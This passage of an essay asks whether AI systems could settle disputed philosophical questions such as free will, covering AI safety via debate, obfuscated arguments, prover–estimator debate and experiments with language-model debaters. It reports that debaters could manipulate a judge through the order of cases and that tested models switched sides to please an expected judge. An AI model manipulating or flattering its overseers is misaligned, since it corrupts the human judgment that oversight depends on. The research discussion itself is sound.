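The analogy refutes the view that an unverifiable claim must be unknowable, but it is less helpful on the questions that divide philosophers. Everyone already rejects the leprechaun without needing an argument. Arguments did lead philosophers to reject positivism and average utilitarianism, but those arguments refuted specific theories, which philosophers are already fairly good at doing.

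Bentham's Bulldog offers the Sleeping Beauty problem as a case in which a positive answer is known. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first time. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that the answer is one-third, but concedes that readers may prefer another example. Other people who understand the problem just as well say one-half. So the case for positive knowledge relies on claims as disputed as the ones AI systems would have to settle.

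The reply about human intuitions also has a drawback. A system that learns from human writing that agony is bad will also learn both the view that a free person must be the ultimate source of her actions and the view that she needn't be, so it would inherit human disagreement along with human insight.

Bentham's Bulldog considers several ways AI systems might become good at philosophy. In the most cautious scenario, future models resemble today's but state claims and find objections better than the best human philosophers. Bentham's Bulldog thinks such systems would probably be as far from converging as philosophers are. A more hopeful possibility is that whatever makes a system superintelligent also makes it good at philosophy. But careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs consistent with one another, so a system with the wrong starting points would stay wrong.

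### The ladder and Shulman's plan

Two of the essay's proposals are more specific. The first, which Bentham's Bulldog calls the escalating ladder, relies on the fact that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Most philosophers could not have written Derek Parfit's books, but they can tell that the books are very good. The ladder would work like this:

1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions.
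2. Developers use the grades to train systems that reason somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

Developers could also build several ladders with different models and compare their conclusions. Agreement would be some evidence that the shared conclusions were true, and people could withhold trust on the questions where the ladders disagreed.

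Bentham's Bulldog names two ways this could fail. At some level, AI systems might no longer be able to recognize philosophy that is better than their own. Or good philosophy might be compatible with opposite conclusions, so that the ideal Kantian is no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. The essay's answer to the second worry is that biologists above a certain level of competence can see that evolution is true, and philosophers above a certain level may likewise be able to see that a moral theory is true.

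The second worry is more serious, because human philosophers already provide some evidence for it. Philosophers on both sides of the free will debate would give very high grades to both David Lewis, a compatibilist, and van Inwagen, an incompatibilist. A ladder that starts from such judgments would reward both styles of reasoning. After ten generations it might produce a far better Lewis and a far better van Inwagen who still disagreed about whether people can do things that would have required a slightly different law of nature. Biologists are in a different position, because any competent person can examine the fossils and genes that support evolution.

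The second proposal comes from Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI. Developers would train superintelligent systems to form beliefs in different ways. Some might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, while others might rely on simple general principles. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then put the philosophical questions to whichever systems did best, or to a mixture of the best ones. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan.

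Choosing systems by their record on checkable questions has the great advantage that nobody needs to judge any philosophy. Its weakness, as the essay acknowledges, is that good methods for checkable questions may not be good methods for the others. Suppose the systems that prefer simple principles do best at forecasting. One reason might be that complicated forecasting models tend to fit accidents in past data that won't recur, which is no reason to expect the true moral theory to be simple. If developers trusted these systems on moral questions anyway, they might end up with a very simple theory, such as utilitarianism, because simple models forecast better from noisy data.

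The tests also can't distinguish between systems that differ only on unverifiable questions. Two systems could reason identically about stars, proteins and elections, and so get the same score on every test, but give opposite answers about punishment because only one finds it obvious that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this difficulty and says that in morality a system may need the right starting intuitions as well as the right methods.

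The essay expresses the hope that superintelligent systems would have better intuitions than ours because they would lack common human biases. People tend to neglect the scale of a disaster, for instance, because they can't picture a million deaths. Correcting this error would be valuable and could settle some moral disputes. But nobody has shown that a similar bias explains why some people think determinism rules out freedom and others don't.

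### If philosophy is like other sciences

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, argues that if AI systems can automate the other sciences, they should be able to automate philosophy too, without any special plan. It starts from Williamson's view that philosophy is a science, though a non-natural one like mathematics, and that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. On this view, philosophers use many of the same methods as other researchers and make progress through many small contributions rather than a few large ones. Many copies of an AI system could therefore work on small parts of a question at the same time.

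The post's author thinks Williamson is probably wrong and finds Wei Dai's view more plausible. Dai, a writer on AI safety, thinks philosophy needs methods we understand much less well than those of science. But even if Williamson is right, it doesn't follow that automated philosophers would agree. If Cappelen is right, economists and psychologists are as divided over their main questions as philosophers are, even though they are doing science. Automated philosophers working as Williamson describes might keep improving their models of knowledge without refuting the skeptic.

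Human philosophers seldom build on one another's results. Many copies of an AI system could do so more easily, because they could divide up a question and trust each other's work. They would still need some shared assumptions, and copies that started from different ones might form rival schools, as people do.

Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, have a more modest aim. They want tools for human philosophers, and leave aside AI systems that do philosophy for themselves. They describe six kinds, which would:

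- recommend relevant literature and ideas
- summarize what people have written
- map how positions support or conflict with one another
- simulate a particular philosopher or a defender of a particular view
- translate arguments into formal logic
- work out the consequences of large sets of claims

They argue that philosophers with such tools would find more of their own mistakes and more alternatives to their views, and so would be more likely to reach the truth. They also think the tools could reduce disagreement "for the right reasons", by helping philosophers find the arguments and objections that matter most to one another. When unbiased, able people come to agree this way, their agreement is some evidence that they are right.

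The tools would surely help, but some of them would mainly clarify the options. The reasoning tool, for example, would take in hundreds of claims about the mind and return the consistent sets. If it returned one set containing physicalism and another containing dualism, a philosopher would still have to choose. Clay and Ontiveros expect AI to affect philosophy about as much as writing did. Writing transformed the subject by letting philosophers answer people they had never met and build on work from centuries earlier. But it did not end philosophical disagreement, since nearly everything we know about that disagreement comes from the period after philosophers began to write.

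### The record in mathematics

Optimists can point to mathematics, where AI systems have recently done much better than people. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the leading systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. Within a few months, AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of these problems. A few years earlier, critics were mocking the leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed.

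OpenAI gave a single model about 4,000 problems and in October released results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model completely solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. They estimate the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than look for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

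The model also found connections that specialists had missed. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment by Roman Sauer, who had used an idea from one branch of mathematics to solve problems in another. The model applied his technique to two further problems that he thought could hardly be more different. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. One would expect such discoveries from a reader who knows the whole literature, and philosophers could benefit from such a reader too.

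These results should make anyone cautious about saying that AI will never be able to do something. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, forecasters were still predicting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 2035 a week before it arrived. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", but the big questions of philosophy have no such test.

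Tests are useful for sorting a model's answers as well as for training it. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about nine-tenths of the problems, but this did little harm because people could set the failures aside. Leech and colleagues note that 42% of the results came with a proof that a computer can check. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and another fourteen needed repairs. If a model gave 4,000 answers to philosophical questions and a tenth of them were correct, the correct ones would be of little use to anyone who couldn't pick them out.

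### From proofs to premises

Mathematicians start their proofs from axioms they all accept, so AI systems' record in mathematics is excellent evidence that these systems can find distant consequences of what people already believe. But philosophers' arguments for strong conclusions nearly always include a premise that opponents can deny. Whether AI systems could settle the big questions therefore depends on whether philosophers lack reasoning power or shared premises.

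Human philosophers may fall further short in reasoning power than they realize. Van Inwagen's formal version of the Consequence Argument takes seven lines. Philosophers have good reason to keep their arguments short, because every doubtful premise adds to the doubt about the conclusion. But an argument that used only consensus premises could run to thousands of steps and still be decisive, and hardly anyone has looked for one that long. Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years although a proof existed. So philosophers' failure to find a decisive argument about free will is not strong evidence that none exists.

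Still, the closest examples suggest that such arguments would settle only part of the dispute. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers lists a few cases where a formal or scientific result has put serious pressure on a philosophical view. Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms leaves some arithmetical statements undecided if it is rich enough for arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. This seriously weakened the formalists' attempt to explain mathematics as the manipulation of symbols by rules. Einstein's theory of relativity similarly weakened the view that only the present exists. Yet modified versions of both views still have serious defenders. Chalmers adds that such results have rarely produced agreement in ethics or the theory of knowledge, which are further from both mathematics and physics.

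Mathematicians, too, sometimes lack the accepted premises they need to settle a question. The first problem on Hilbert's list is whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, neither prove nor refute that such a set exists. No AI system can settle the question by reasoning better from the same axioms. Somebody has to propose a new axiom and persuade others to accept it, and set theorists disagree about which one to accept, much as philosophers disagree about premises.

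The Consequence Argument is an example of how the two kinds of work might combine. With a system as good as those that now prove theorems, van Inwagen might have learned within days that his rule Beta had a counterexample, repaired the rule and proved the new version valid, which would have saved philosophers decades. They would then have reached the dispute between Lewis and van Inwagen about what people in a deterministic world are able to do, where neither makes a mistake that a proof checker would catch.

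To get further, an AI system would have to find a new premise about ability that both sides would accept. Sauer's reaction shows that AI systems can surprise experts with new ideas. But in mathematics, a finished proof shows that a new idea works. People who see which conclusion a new premise about free will leads to can reject the premise for that reason.

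## The case that AI debate would meet the same limits

In an AI debate, the judge decides whether to accept a disputed premise. She doesn't need to know much about the subject, and in theory debate lets her decide questions far too hard for her to answer alone.

### What a judge can decide with help

Irving and colleagues propose debate for questions that people can't answer themselves and whose correct answers they wouldn't recognize. Their paper describes simpler ways of using people's judgment for other questions. If people can answer a question, an AI system can learn to imitate them. If they can't, but would recognize a correct answer, the system can propose answers for them to check.

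One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater lies and says there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can check whether any one number is prime but doesn't want to check them all, so the judge asks the debater how many are below 500. The debater says 95, which leaves 74 above. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too, and her opponent points to the 74. The debater then has to split the upper range in the same way. After about ten rounds the dispute is about a single number, perhaps 961, which she has counted as prime. The judge checks that 961 is 31 × 31, and the debater loses. For the primes below a number with a hundred digits, the debate would take only about 330 rounds, although that range contains more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

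Irving and colleagues prove that debate can handle a large class of problems called PSPACE. It contains every problem that a computer could solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation took. For any such problem, two perfect debaters would lead a suitable judge to the right answer, with the judge making only quick, routine checks.

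The proof treats a debate as a game. Every PSPACE problem is equivalent to asking whether the first debater can always win. This means there is a first move such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further move, and so on, until the judge checks the final position and says yes. Similarly, a novice at Go can count the score when the game is over, even though she can't tell whether a champion's opening move is good.

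Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since they don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in the class. The theorem also requires the debate to end in a step that the judge gets right, and this condition matters a great deal for philosophy. In the theorem she can't get that step wrong, because the right answer to the problem is defined in terms of her final check. Irving and colleagues also note that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the judge the coin.

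Their experiment met the condition. The judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. When two debaters with rival answers chose which pixels to reveal, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, up from 59.4% without a debate. The debaters could choose misleading pixels, but they couldn't lie about a pixel's color.

### A debate about the Consequence Argument

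Suppose two AI systems debate whether people could act freely if determinism were true. One defends compatibilism and the other attacks it with the Consequence Argument. In Irving and colleagues' game, a debater who switches arguments loses, so the incompatibilist can't use van Inwagen's original rule Beta and repair it after the compatibilist raises the counterexample of the coin in Allison's pocket. The incompatibilist must anticipate this counterexample and use the repaired rule from the start.

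The compatibilist attacks the step from our powerlessness over the past and the laws of nature to powerlessness over our own actions. He can reject the transfer rule in the original argument, but the rule is valid in the repaired version, so there he rejects the premise that nobody can do anything that would have required a different law. Both replies rely on the claim that Allison was able to stay in, even though she would have done so only if the past or the laws had been slightly different.

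The judge must now rule on this claim. The incompatibilist says it implies that Allison has the power to perform miracles, and the compatibilist replies that she would not have caused any miracle. The two systems have reduced a large dispute to one short question, as Irving and colleagues hoped. But the judge can't look up the answer, so she has to go by what she finds plausible, including what she already thinks about free will.

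Two judges can follow the same debate, make no mistakes in reasoning, and still reach opposite verdicts because they began with different levels of confidence in compatibilism. Suppose the first judge is 70% confident in compatibilism before the debate and thinks the incompatibilist's premise, considered by itself, is 90% likely. If she treated the two claims as unrelated, she gave a 63% probability to both being true. The debate shows her that they can't both be true, so she has to rule out that possibility. Compatibilism accounts for only 7 of the remaining 37 percentage points, so her confidence in it falls to 19% and she rules for the incompatibilist. The second judge finds the premise equally plausible but starts out 97% confident in compatibilism. Her confidence falls only to 76%, so she rules for the compatibilist.

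According to Irving and colleagues, a debate should continue until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess correctly. The sign that it has reached one is that the losing debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. This sign is reliable in the debate about a vacation in Bali, because a debater could show a mistaken judge the passport rules. In a debate about free will, the second judge could be wrong and still be impossible to persuade.

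The debate still achieved a good deal. It lowered the two judges' confidence in compatibilism by 51 and 21 points and showed both of them what they have to deny to keep the view. Anyone who reads the transcript can also see which claim the verdict depended on, and ignore the verdict if they reject that claim.

But most users might never see a transcript. Debate is mainly a way to train AI systems, and Irving and colleagues point out that a trained system can give its answer without debating. If most judges had reacted like the second one, the system would have learned to say that free will is compatible with determinism. Its users could easily mistake the judges' starting opinion for something the system had discovered.

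### When the true answer wins

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) use a simple mathematical model to study when the most persuasive answer is also true. The model treats the world as a long list of features. In each round, each debater reveals one feature, and the judge revises her opinion by the rules of probability. After the last round, she rewards the debater whose answer is closer to her final opinion. Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer wins if the question depends on no more features than there are rounds, because either debater can then reveal every relevant feature, whatever the other does.

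With fewer rounds, the judge can end up learning nothing about the answer. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of three face-down cards are red, and the judge thinks each card is equally likely to be red or black. In three rounds, an honest debater can turn over all three. In two rounds, she can turn over only two, while her opponent turns over irrelevant cards. The judge still gives each answer a 50% chance, so being right gives the honest debater no advantage.

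Longer debates might not settle philosophical questions, because a judge of philosophy lacks two advantages that the model's judge has. The model's judge has a prior, meaning her opinion before she sees any evidence, that matches the actual chances of each possible world. She also knows how the answer depends on the features, so if she sees all three cards, she knows whether the number of red ones is odd. A judge who knew every fact about Allison's brain, her upbringing and the laws of nature would still have to decide whether those facts make Allison's decision free. A compatibilist and an incompatibilist could agree on all those facts and still disagree about whether the decision is free.

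### Arguments too long to check

A judge can also fail because an argument is too long. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what someone would have to show to rely on debate for making AI systems safe. One obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which the paper's online version defines as an argument that both debaters know to be flawed, although neither has enough computing power to find the flaw.

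Suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument with a million steps, exactly one of which is wrong. Her opponent knows that the conclusion is false but does not know which step is wrong. If he must choose one at random, he has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error, and the judge will find nothing wrong with any other step.

Obfuscated arguments pose a different problem from deniable premises. An obfuscated argument contains a mistake that everyone would recognize if somebody could find it, so faster computers or a better form of debate might help. In the debate about free will, both sides found the disputed claim almost at once, and it fits in a sentence, but they disagree about whether it is true.

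One proposed remedy is prover–estimator debate, which researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute developed in 2025. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is. The estimator can therefore express doubt about an argument without finding the exact flaw. The sketch's online version expresses optimism that this method can avoid obfuscated arguments if the question is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the lowest-level claims don't change the overall answer. If the question is unstable, the method gives no answer, which makes it safe but not always useful.

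Many philosophical questions are probably unstable in this sense. Suppose a conclusion depends on four independent premises. If the judge assigns each a probability of 86%, the chance that all four are true is about 55%. If she assigns each 82%, it is about 45%. Careful people could easily differ by four percentage points on a premise such as whether someone can do what would have required a different law of nature. Prover–estimator debate might correctly return no answer here, which is better than a confident mistake but leaves the question unresolved.

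The same document compares a debate with an imaginary process in which people hear every possible argument and counterargument and judge how each line of argument ends. A real debate follows only one line, but good debaters should choose it so that the result is the same. Obfuscated arguments can make the real debate reach a different result from the full process. A deniable premise would be a problem even in the full process, because people with different starting opinions would judge many of the endings differently, unless one of the lines contained a decisive argument that nobody has found yet.

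Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest things to secure. Random errors should cancel out over many rounds of training, but errors that most judges share will not. In mathematics, researchers can compare the judges' rulings with known answers. Where no answer is known, they can only check whether the rulings look reasonable and whether the judges show known biases. If most judges were wrong about free will, their rulings might look reasonable to researchers who made the same mistake.

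The sketch's online version also warns that a debater could use a term in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who saw only one part wouldn't notice. "Free will" would be easy to misuse this way, since philosophers use it for several different things. Prover–estimator debate doesn't penalize such inconsistency, but another method, which lets debaters cross-examine each other, does.

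### Debates without a last round

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, thinks that philosophy looks like an endless game of debate. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he contrasts it with mathematics, where a proof can end a dispute, perhaps after a few more rounds of finding and fixing mistakes. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of rounds that would be enough for every question. A debate about the primes below 1,000 takes about ten rounds, but nobody can say how many it would take to settle a debate about free will.

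Dai also compares philosophy to a kind of computer that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber described. Unlike an ordinary program, which prints an answer and stops, this machine can change what it has printed. It counts as having solved a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last answer is correct. For example, such a machine could work out whether some program will ever finish running. It first prints "no", then runs the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program finishes. Its last answer is always right, but someone who reads "no", even after a thousand years, can't tell whether the machine will change it later.

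If philosophy is like this, the 59% of philosophers who favor compatibilism may already have the final answer, and nobody would know. The comparison may even be too generous to philosophy, because it assumes that the machine eventually settles on the right answer, whereas philosophers may never settle on anything or may settle on a mistake. Scientists also revise their theories without knowing which version will be the last, but they can test how well the present version works, so they don't have to wait for the last one before using it.

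Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and what they learn gradually changes how they do both. It may be fairly easy to train an AI system to imitate how people evaluate arguments, and then search for the arguments that score best. AI debate is quite close to this, especially when a trained model stands in for the human judge. Dai thinks this might work but doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it would. It leaves out the gradual change in how people propose and evaluate arguments. A judge who spent ten years studying free will might come to evaluate arguments in ways nobody could have predicted from her first thousand verdicts.

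A commenter on the post suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they agree, much as Bentham's Bulldog later proposed comparing several ladders. Dai replied that all the models could fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test.

### The exchange of 2025

Dai raised a related worry in the discussion of the online version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. He thinks human philosophy is path dependent, meaning that people's conclusions depend on which ideas they met first, and that people accept bad arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. He points to the split between analytic and continental philosophy, and to the many analytic philosophers who disagree strongly and rarely change their minds. He hopes people left to themselves can still make progress, but says the process "seems pretty fragile and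 probably can't withstand much external optimization pressure." Training a debater applies this kind of pressure, because it searches a vast number of possible arguments for the ones that win.

In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, the order of the footbridge and trolley cases seems to have affected philosophers' answers, which is some evidence of path dependence. An AI debater that knew this could present the cases in whichever order favored its side. Its opponent could point this out, but the judge still wouldn't know which order gives the undistorted answer. Bourget and Chalmers found no such effect elsewhere, so philosophers' opinions may be more stable than Dai fears, at least when only the order changes. Nobody has tested how well those opinions hold up against a system trained to change them.

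Another commenter expected two superhuman debaters to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" rather than explaining subtle truths. One of the sketch's authors replied that she was also unsure, but thought honesty had a better chance when a debater could lose the whole debate over one inconsistency. That hope is reasonable where manipulation requires a debater to contradict itself, but a debater who manipulates the judge by presenting the most appealing cases first may never contradict itself.

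Geoffrey Irving broadly agreed with Dai's concerns. He proposed assuming that people are usually right about ordinary questions, and looking for forms of debate that report uncertainty when they lead the judge too far from such questions. He also suggested that people could write down formal theories of part of a subject, check them against familiar cases and then rely on the theories. Dai answered that he knew of no formal solution to a philosophical problem that had held up over time, and that several had looked good until people examined them more closely. Irving replied that some of these theories were like Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works very well across a large range of cases.

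Dai was not satisfied, because nobody can say exactly where the philosophical theories work. He asked what would happen if an AI system used Newton's laws to answer every question in physics, particularly if an adversary was looking for cases where those laws fail.

The next reply, probably also by Irving, gives the best defense of debate in this exchange. Suppose people believe theory A, AI systems have discovered a better theory B, and no debate can convince people of B. A debater may still be able to show that a question lies outside the range where people have tested A. People would then know not to trust A's answer, even if they didn't learn the right one. Physicists, for instance, noticed that Newton's theory was failing long before they had relativity or quantum theory to replace it.

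A debater could help with questions about free will by identifying cases where a common assumption is unreliable. Courts usually assume that someone acted freely if nobody forced her and she knew what she was doing. That works well enough for an ordinary theft, but a debater could warn against relying on it for someone who was secretly brainwashed, even without offering a better theory of freedom.

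However, the comparison with physics has a weak point. Physicists found out where Newton's theory fails by measuring things, such as the orbit of Mercury. Philosophers usually say that a theory fails when it gives the wrong verdict about a case, but they often disagree about whether a verdict is wrong. For example, they disagree about whether Frankfurt's theory is wrong to count a brainwashed person as free. So a debater could show a judge that a theory's verdict on a case is controversial, but not always that the theory is unreliable there.

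The reply also accepts that people would have to manage without theory B. This is fine if they can safely leave some questions unanswered, but not if their rivals gain a decisive advantage from AI systems that use B. Dai answered that decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, is far more confusing than the reply suggests.

### Costly truths and missing truths

Another participant thought Dai was treating two different problems as one. Some questions have a true answer that would take a great deal of work to find. These may be difficult for AI debate, but they are also common in technical subjects, so researchers will have to deal with them whether or not they care about philosophy. Other questions have no true answer, and people can only deliberate about what they want. The participant put ethics and decision theory in this second group. On this view, there is no true moral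 theory, so debate has not failed if it can't find one.

This distinction is helpful, but it leaves out a third possibility, that a question has a true answer no amount of computing would reveal. Irving and colleagues' hidden coin is an example. The coin landed one way or the other, but the debaters could think about it forever without being able to prove to the judge how it landed. Whether a machine is conscious may be a similar question. It seems to have a true answer, but people who agreed about everything the machine did and every part inside it could still disagree about whether it felt anything.

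Philosophers also disagree about which questions belong in which group. In 2020, 62% of them favored moral realism, so most would say that ethics does have truths to find. To know whether to expect a true answer from a debate about ethics, a judge would first have to settle whether moral realism is correct, which philosophers have disputed for just as long.

Even if the participant is right about ethics, path dependence would still matter. If there is no moral truth and people's conclusions depend on which arguments they hear first, whoever arranges the debate has a large influence on what people end up valuing. The participant accepts that people could lose most of the future's value by deliberating in the wrong way, but regards this as a separate problem from making debate work.

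### Good arguments and persuasive ones

Dai thinks the long-term solution is to understand philosophy itself at least as well as we now understand mathematics and science. He calls this solving metaphilosophy. In a comment on his post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he says that an AI system might then be able to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. A debate judge needs this ability, and nobody knows how to test whether she has it on unverifiable questions.

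Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked in the same discussion why people couldn't build a cooperative AI system first and then solve metaphilosophy with its help. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people had made little progress on it by then, AI probably wouldn't help much either, especially compared with how much it would speed up technology. Shah saw no good argument for this. He suggested that AI might even narrow the gap between philosophy and technology, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and so have more room to improve at it than at technology, though he said this rested on "extremely fragile and probably wrong intuitions". Their disagreement resembles the dispute over whether people are only just below the level that philosophy requires, and neither had much evidence.

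Dai has not become more optimistic since. In June 2026, Forethought published an interview with him about whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether a good future requires philosophers to converge or only requires well-designed institutions. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai says that the minimum needed seems to be a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it, though he would love to hear of another way around the problem. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, he writes that people may have to solve metaphilosophy to defend themselves against persuasive AI systems, and that this could take several decades. He thinks people probably won't reduce all such risks to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development.

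If the breakthrough has to convince everyone, Dai is asking for something philosophers have almost never achieved. They disagree about how to do philosophy as well as about its results, so anyone proposing a theory of good philosophical argument would have to win that dispute too. The most hopeful precedent is logic. Philosophers and mathematicians worked out rules for valid inference that nearly everyone now accepts for most purposes, and computers can apply them. But people could test those rules on many simple arguments whose validity nobody doubted. They would have far fewer undisputed cases for testing a theory of which premises about freedom or morality to accept.

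## What AI systems do when they argue about contested questions

Researchers have begun to run debates between AI models on moral and philosophical questions. People disagree about the answers to these questions, so nobody can check whether the winning side is right. But researchers can still study what persuades an AI judge and whether the debaters change their positions.

### Arguing for what a model already holds

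Irving and colleagues hoped that honest debaters would win because refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier experiments treated lying as defending a wrong answer. A debater who believes a falsehood isn't lying, and might defend it as well as an opponent defends the truth. So they tested whether models argue more persuasively for what they already believe.

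Researchers collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked four models each one five times: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They counted a model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. The models all debated one another and argued both sides. In each debate, each model gave three speeches of about 200 words each, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

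All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own beliefs. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, estimate skill from wins and losses. Carro and colleagues take this result as support for Irving's claim about lying.

However, the judge may simply have shared the debaters' beliefs. It tended to favor the same answer to a question whichever models were debating, with about 85% agreement between its verdicts. Carro and colleagues infer that its prior opinions mattered a good deal. The debaters also held similar opinions. When keeping a promise meant breaking the law, for example, they consistently chose to obey the law. If the judge agreed with the debaters on 80% of the questions and always voted for its own opinion, each debater would win 80% of the time when defending its own belief and 20% when attacking it, even if the arguments had no effect. To rule this out, researchers would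 have to look separately at questions on which the judge and the debaters disagree.

Another result makes this explanation more plausible. Carro and colleagues showed another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater, one for its own belief and one against, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat usually rated the argument against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. So the debaters won more often with the arguments it rated lower, as we would expect if the judge already agreed with their conclusions. Carro and colleagues suggest instead that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they aren't sure this applies to AI.

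Even if the advantage is real, it goes to the debater defending what it believes, whether or not that belief is true. If compatibilism is false but both debaters believe it, the one assigned to defend it will have the advantage. The advantage would help a judge find the truth about free will only if the models' beliefs about free will were already likely to be true.

The debaters also gave up their beliefs easily. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues let a model choose its side and described a judge who would probably disagree with it. For instance, when a model had put duty ahead of revenge, they told it that the judge was vindictive. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to like, but rarely did so when they knew nothing about the judge. Nobody had trained these models to win debates, and training that rewards only winning would probably make them switch more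 often.

### A debate about free will

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) presents CHAL, a system for questions without settled answers. In one experiment, an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" debated whether free will exists. Both debaters and the judge were copies of one OpenAI model, o4-mini, with different instructions.

Giovannelli and Kent ran ten five-round debates under each of three sets of instructions for the judge. The judge scored the arguments by their logic and evidence, by a duty-based theory of ethics, or by both equally. The debaters started from the same positions in every debate.

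| What the judge scored | Empiricist's wins | Supernaturalist's wins | Exchanges left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and evidence | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7.8% |
| Both equally | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 11.8% |
| Ethics | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 73.2% |

(The last row adds up to eleven, presumably because one debate was a tie.)

The winner therefore depended on the judge's standards, although the debaters used much the same arguments throughout. This supports the worry that the outcome of a debate on an unverifiable question mostly reflects the judge's own assumptions. But the ethics-only condition is an odd test, because whether free will exists is not a moral question. The judge in that condition left nearly three quarters of the exchanges unresolved, so the Supernaturalist won on the few it resolved and on the small credit debaters got for surviving a challenge.

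A less obvious problem with the mixed standard is that it let the judge reject a claim partly because it threatened people's moral agency. In one exchange, the Empiricist cited experiments in which magnetic stimulation of the brain changed people's decisions. Giovannelli and Kent report that this evidence resolved the logical dispute, but that the judge reversed the verdict on ethical grounds. It might well be terrible if nobody had free will, but that isn't evidence that anyone has it.

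#### Whether the positions moved

The debaters changed their positions. Each kept a list of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and rated the strength of each item from 0 to 1. When the judge scored only logic and evidence, the Supernaturalist usually lost its claims about a non-physical soul first. It then rebuilt its case around more empirical arguments, and its items of evidence rose from two to almost nine on average. Giovannelli and Kent describe a supernaturalist arguing from neuroscience as "philosophically unrecognizable from its opening position."

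But the rules forced many of these changes in position. Whenever the judge upheld a challenge, the defender had to weaken part of its position, even if it had a good reply. The changes therefore don't necessarily show that the challenges were persuasive.

It is harder to tell whether the two sides came to agree, because neither main score measures agreement. One score averages the points a debater earns by winning exchanges. The other, thesis strength, is the average strength of a debater's claims multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of claims. Three claims with an average strength of 0.8 give 0.60, while nine claims with an average of 0.7 give 0.63, so a debater can raise its score by adding weaker claims. In the ethics-only debates both sides finished at 0.52, which makes their positions equally strong by this formula but doesn't show that they agreed.

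Giovannelli and Kent also added a third debater, a "Phenomenologist", and each debater's final position then varied less from one run to the next. Debaters can become more consistent in this way without moving closer to each other, so this result doesn't show agreement either.

#### What the judge could and couldn't settle

The Empiricist defined free will as responding to reasons without being forced and cited experiments in which people responded to reasons. The Supernaturalist objected that this was circular. The judge sided with the Empiricist, comparing its argument to defining water as H<sub>2</sub>O and then testing a sample.

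The judge was right that the reasoning is valid, but that doesn't settle the main philosophical dispute. Unlike the definition of water, which chemists accept, this definition of free will is a premise that libertarians can and do reject. Experiments on how people respond to reasons can't show that the definition is correct.

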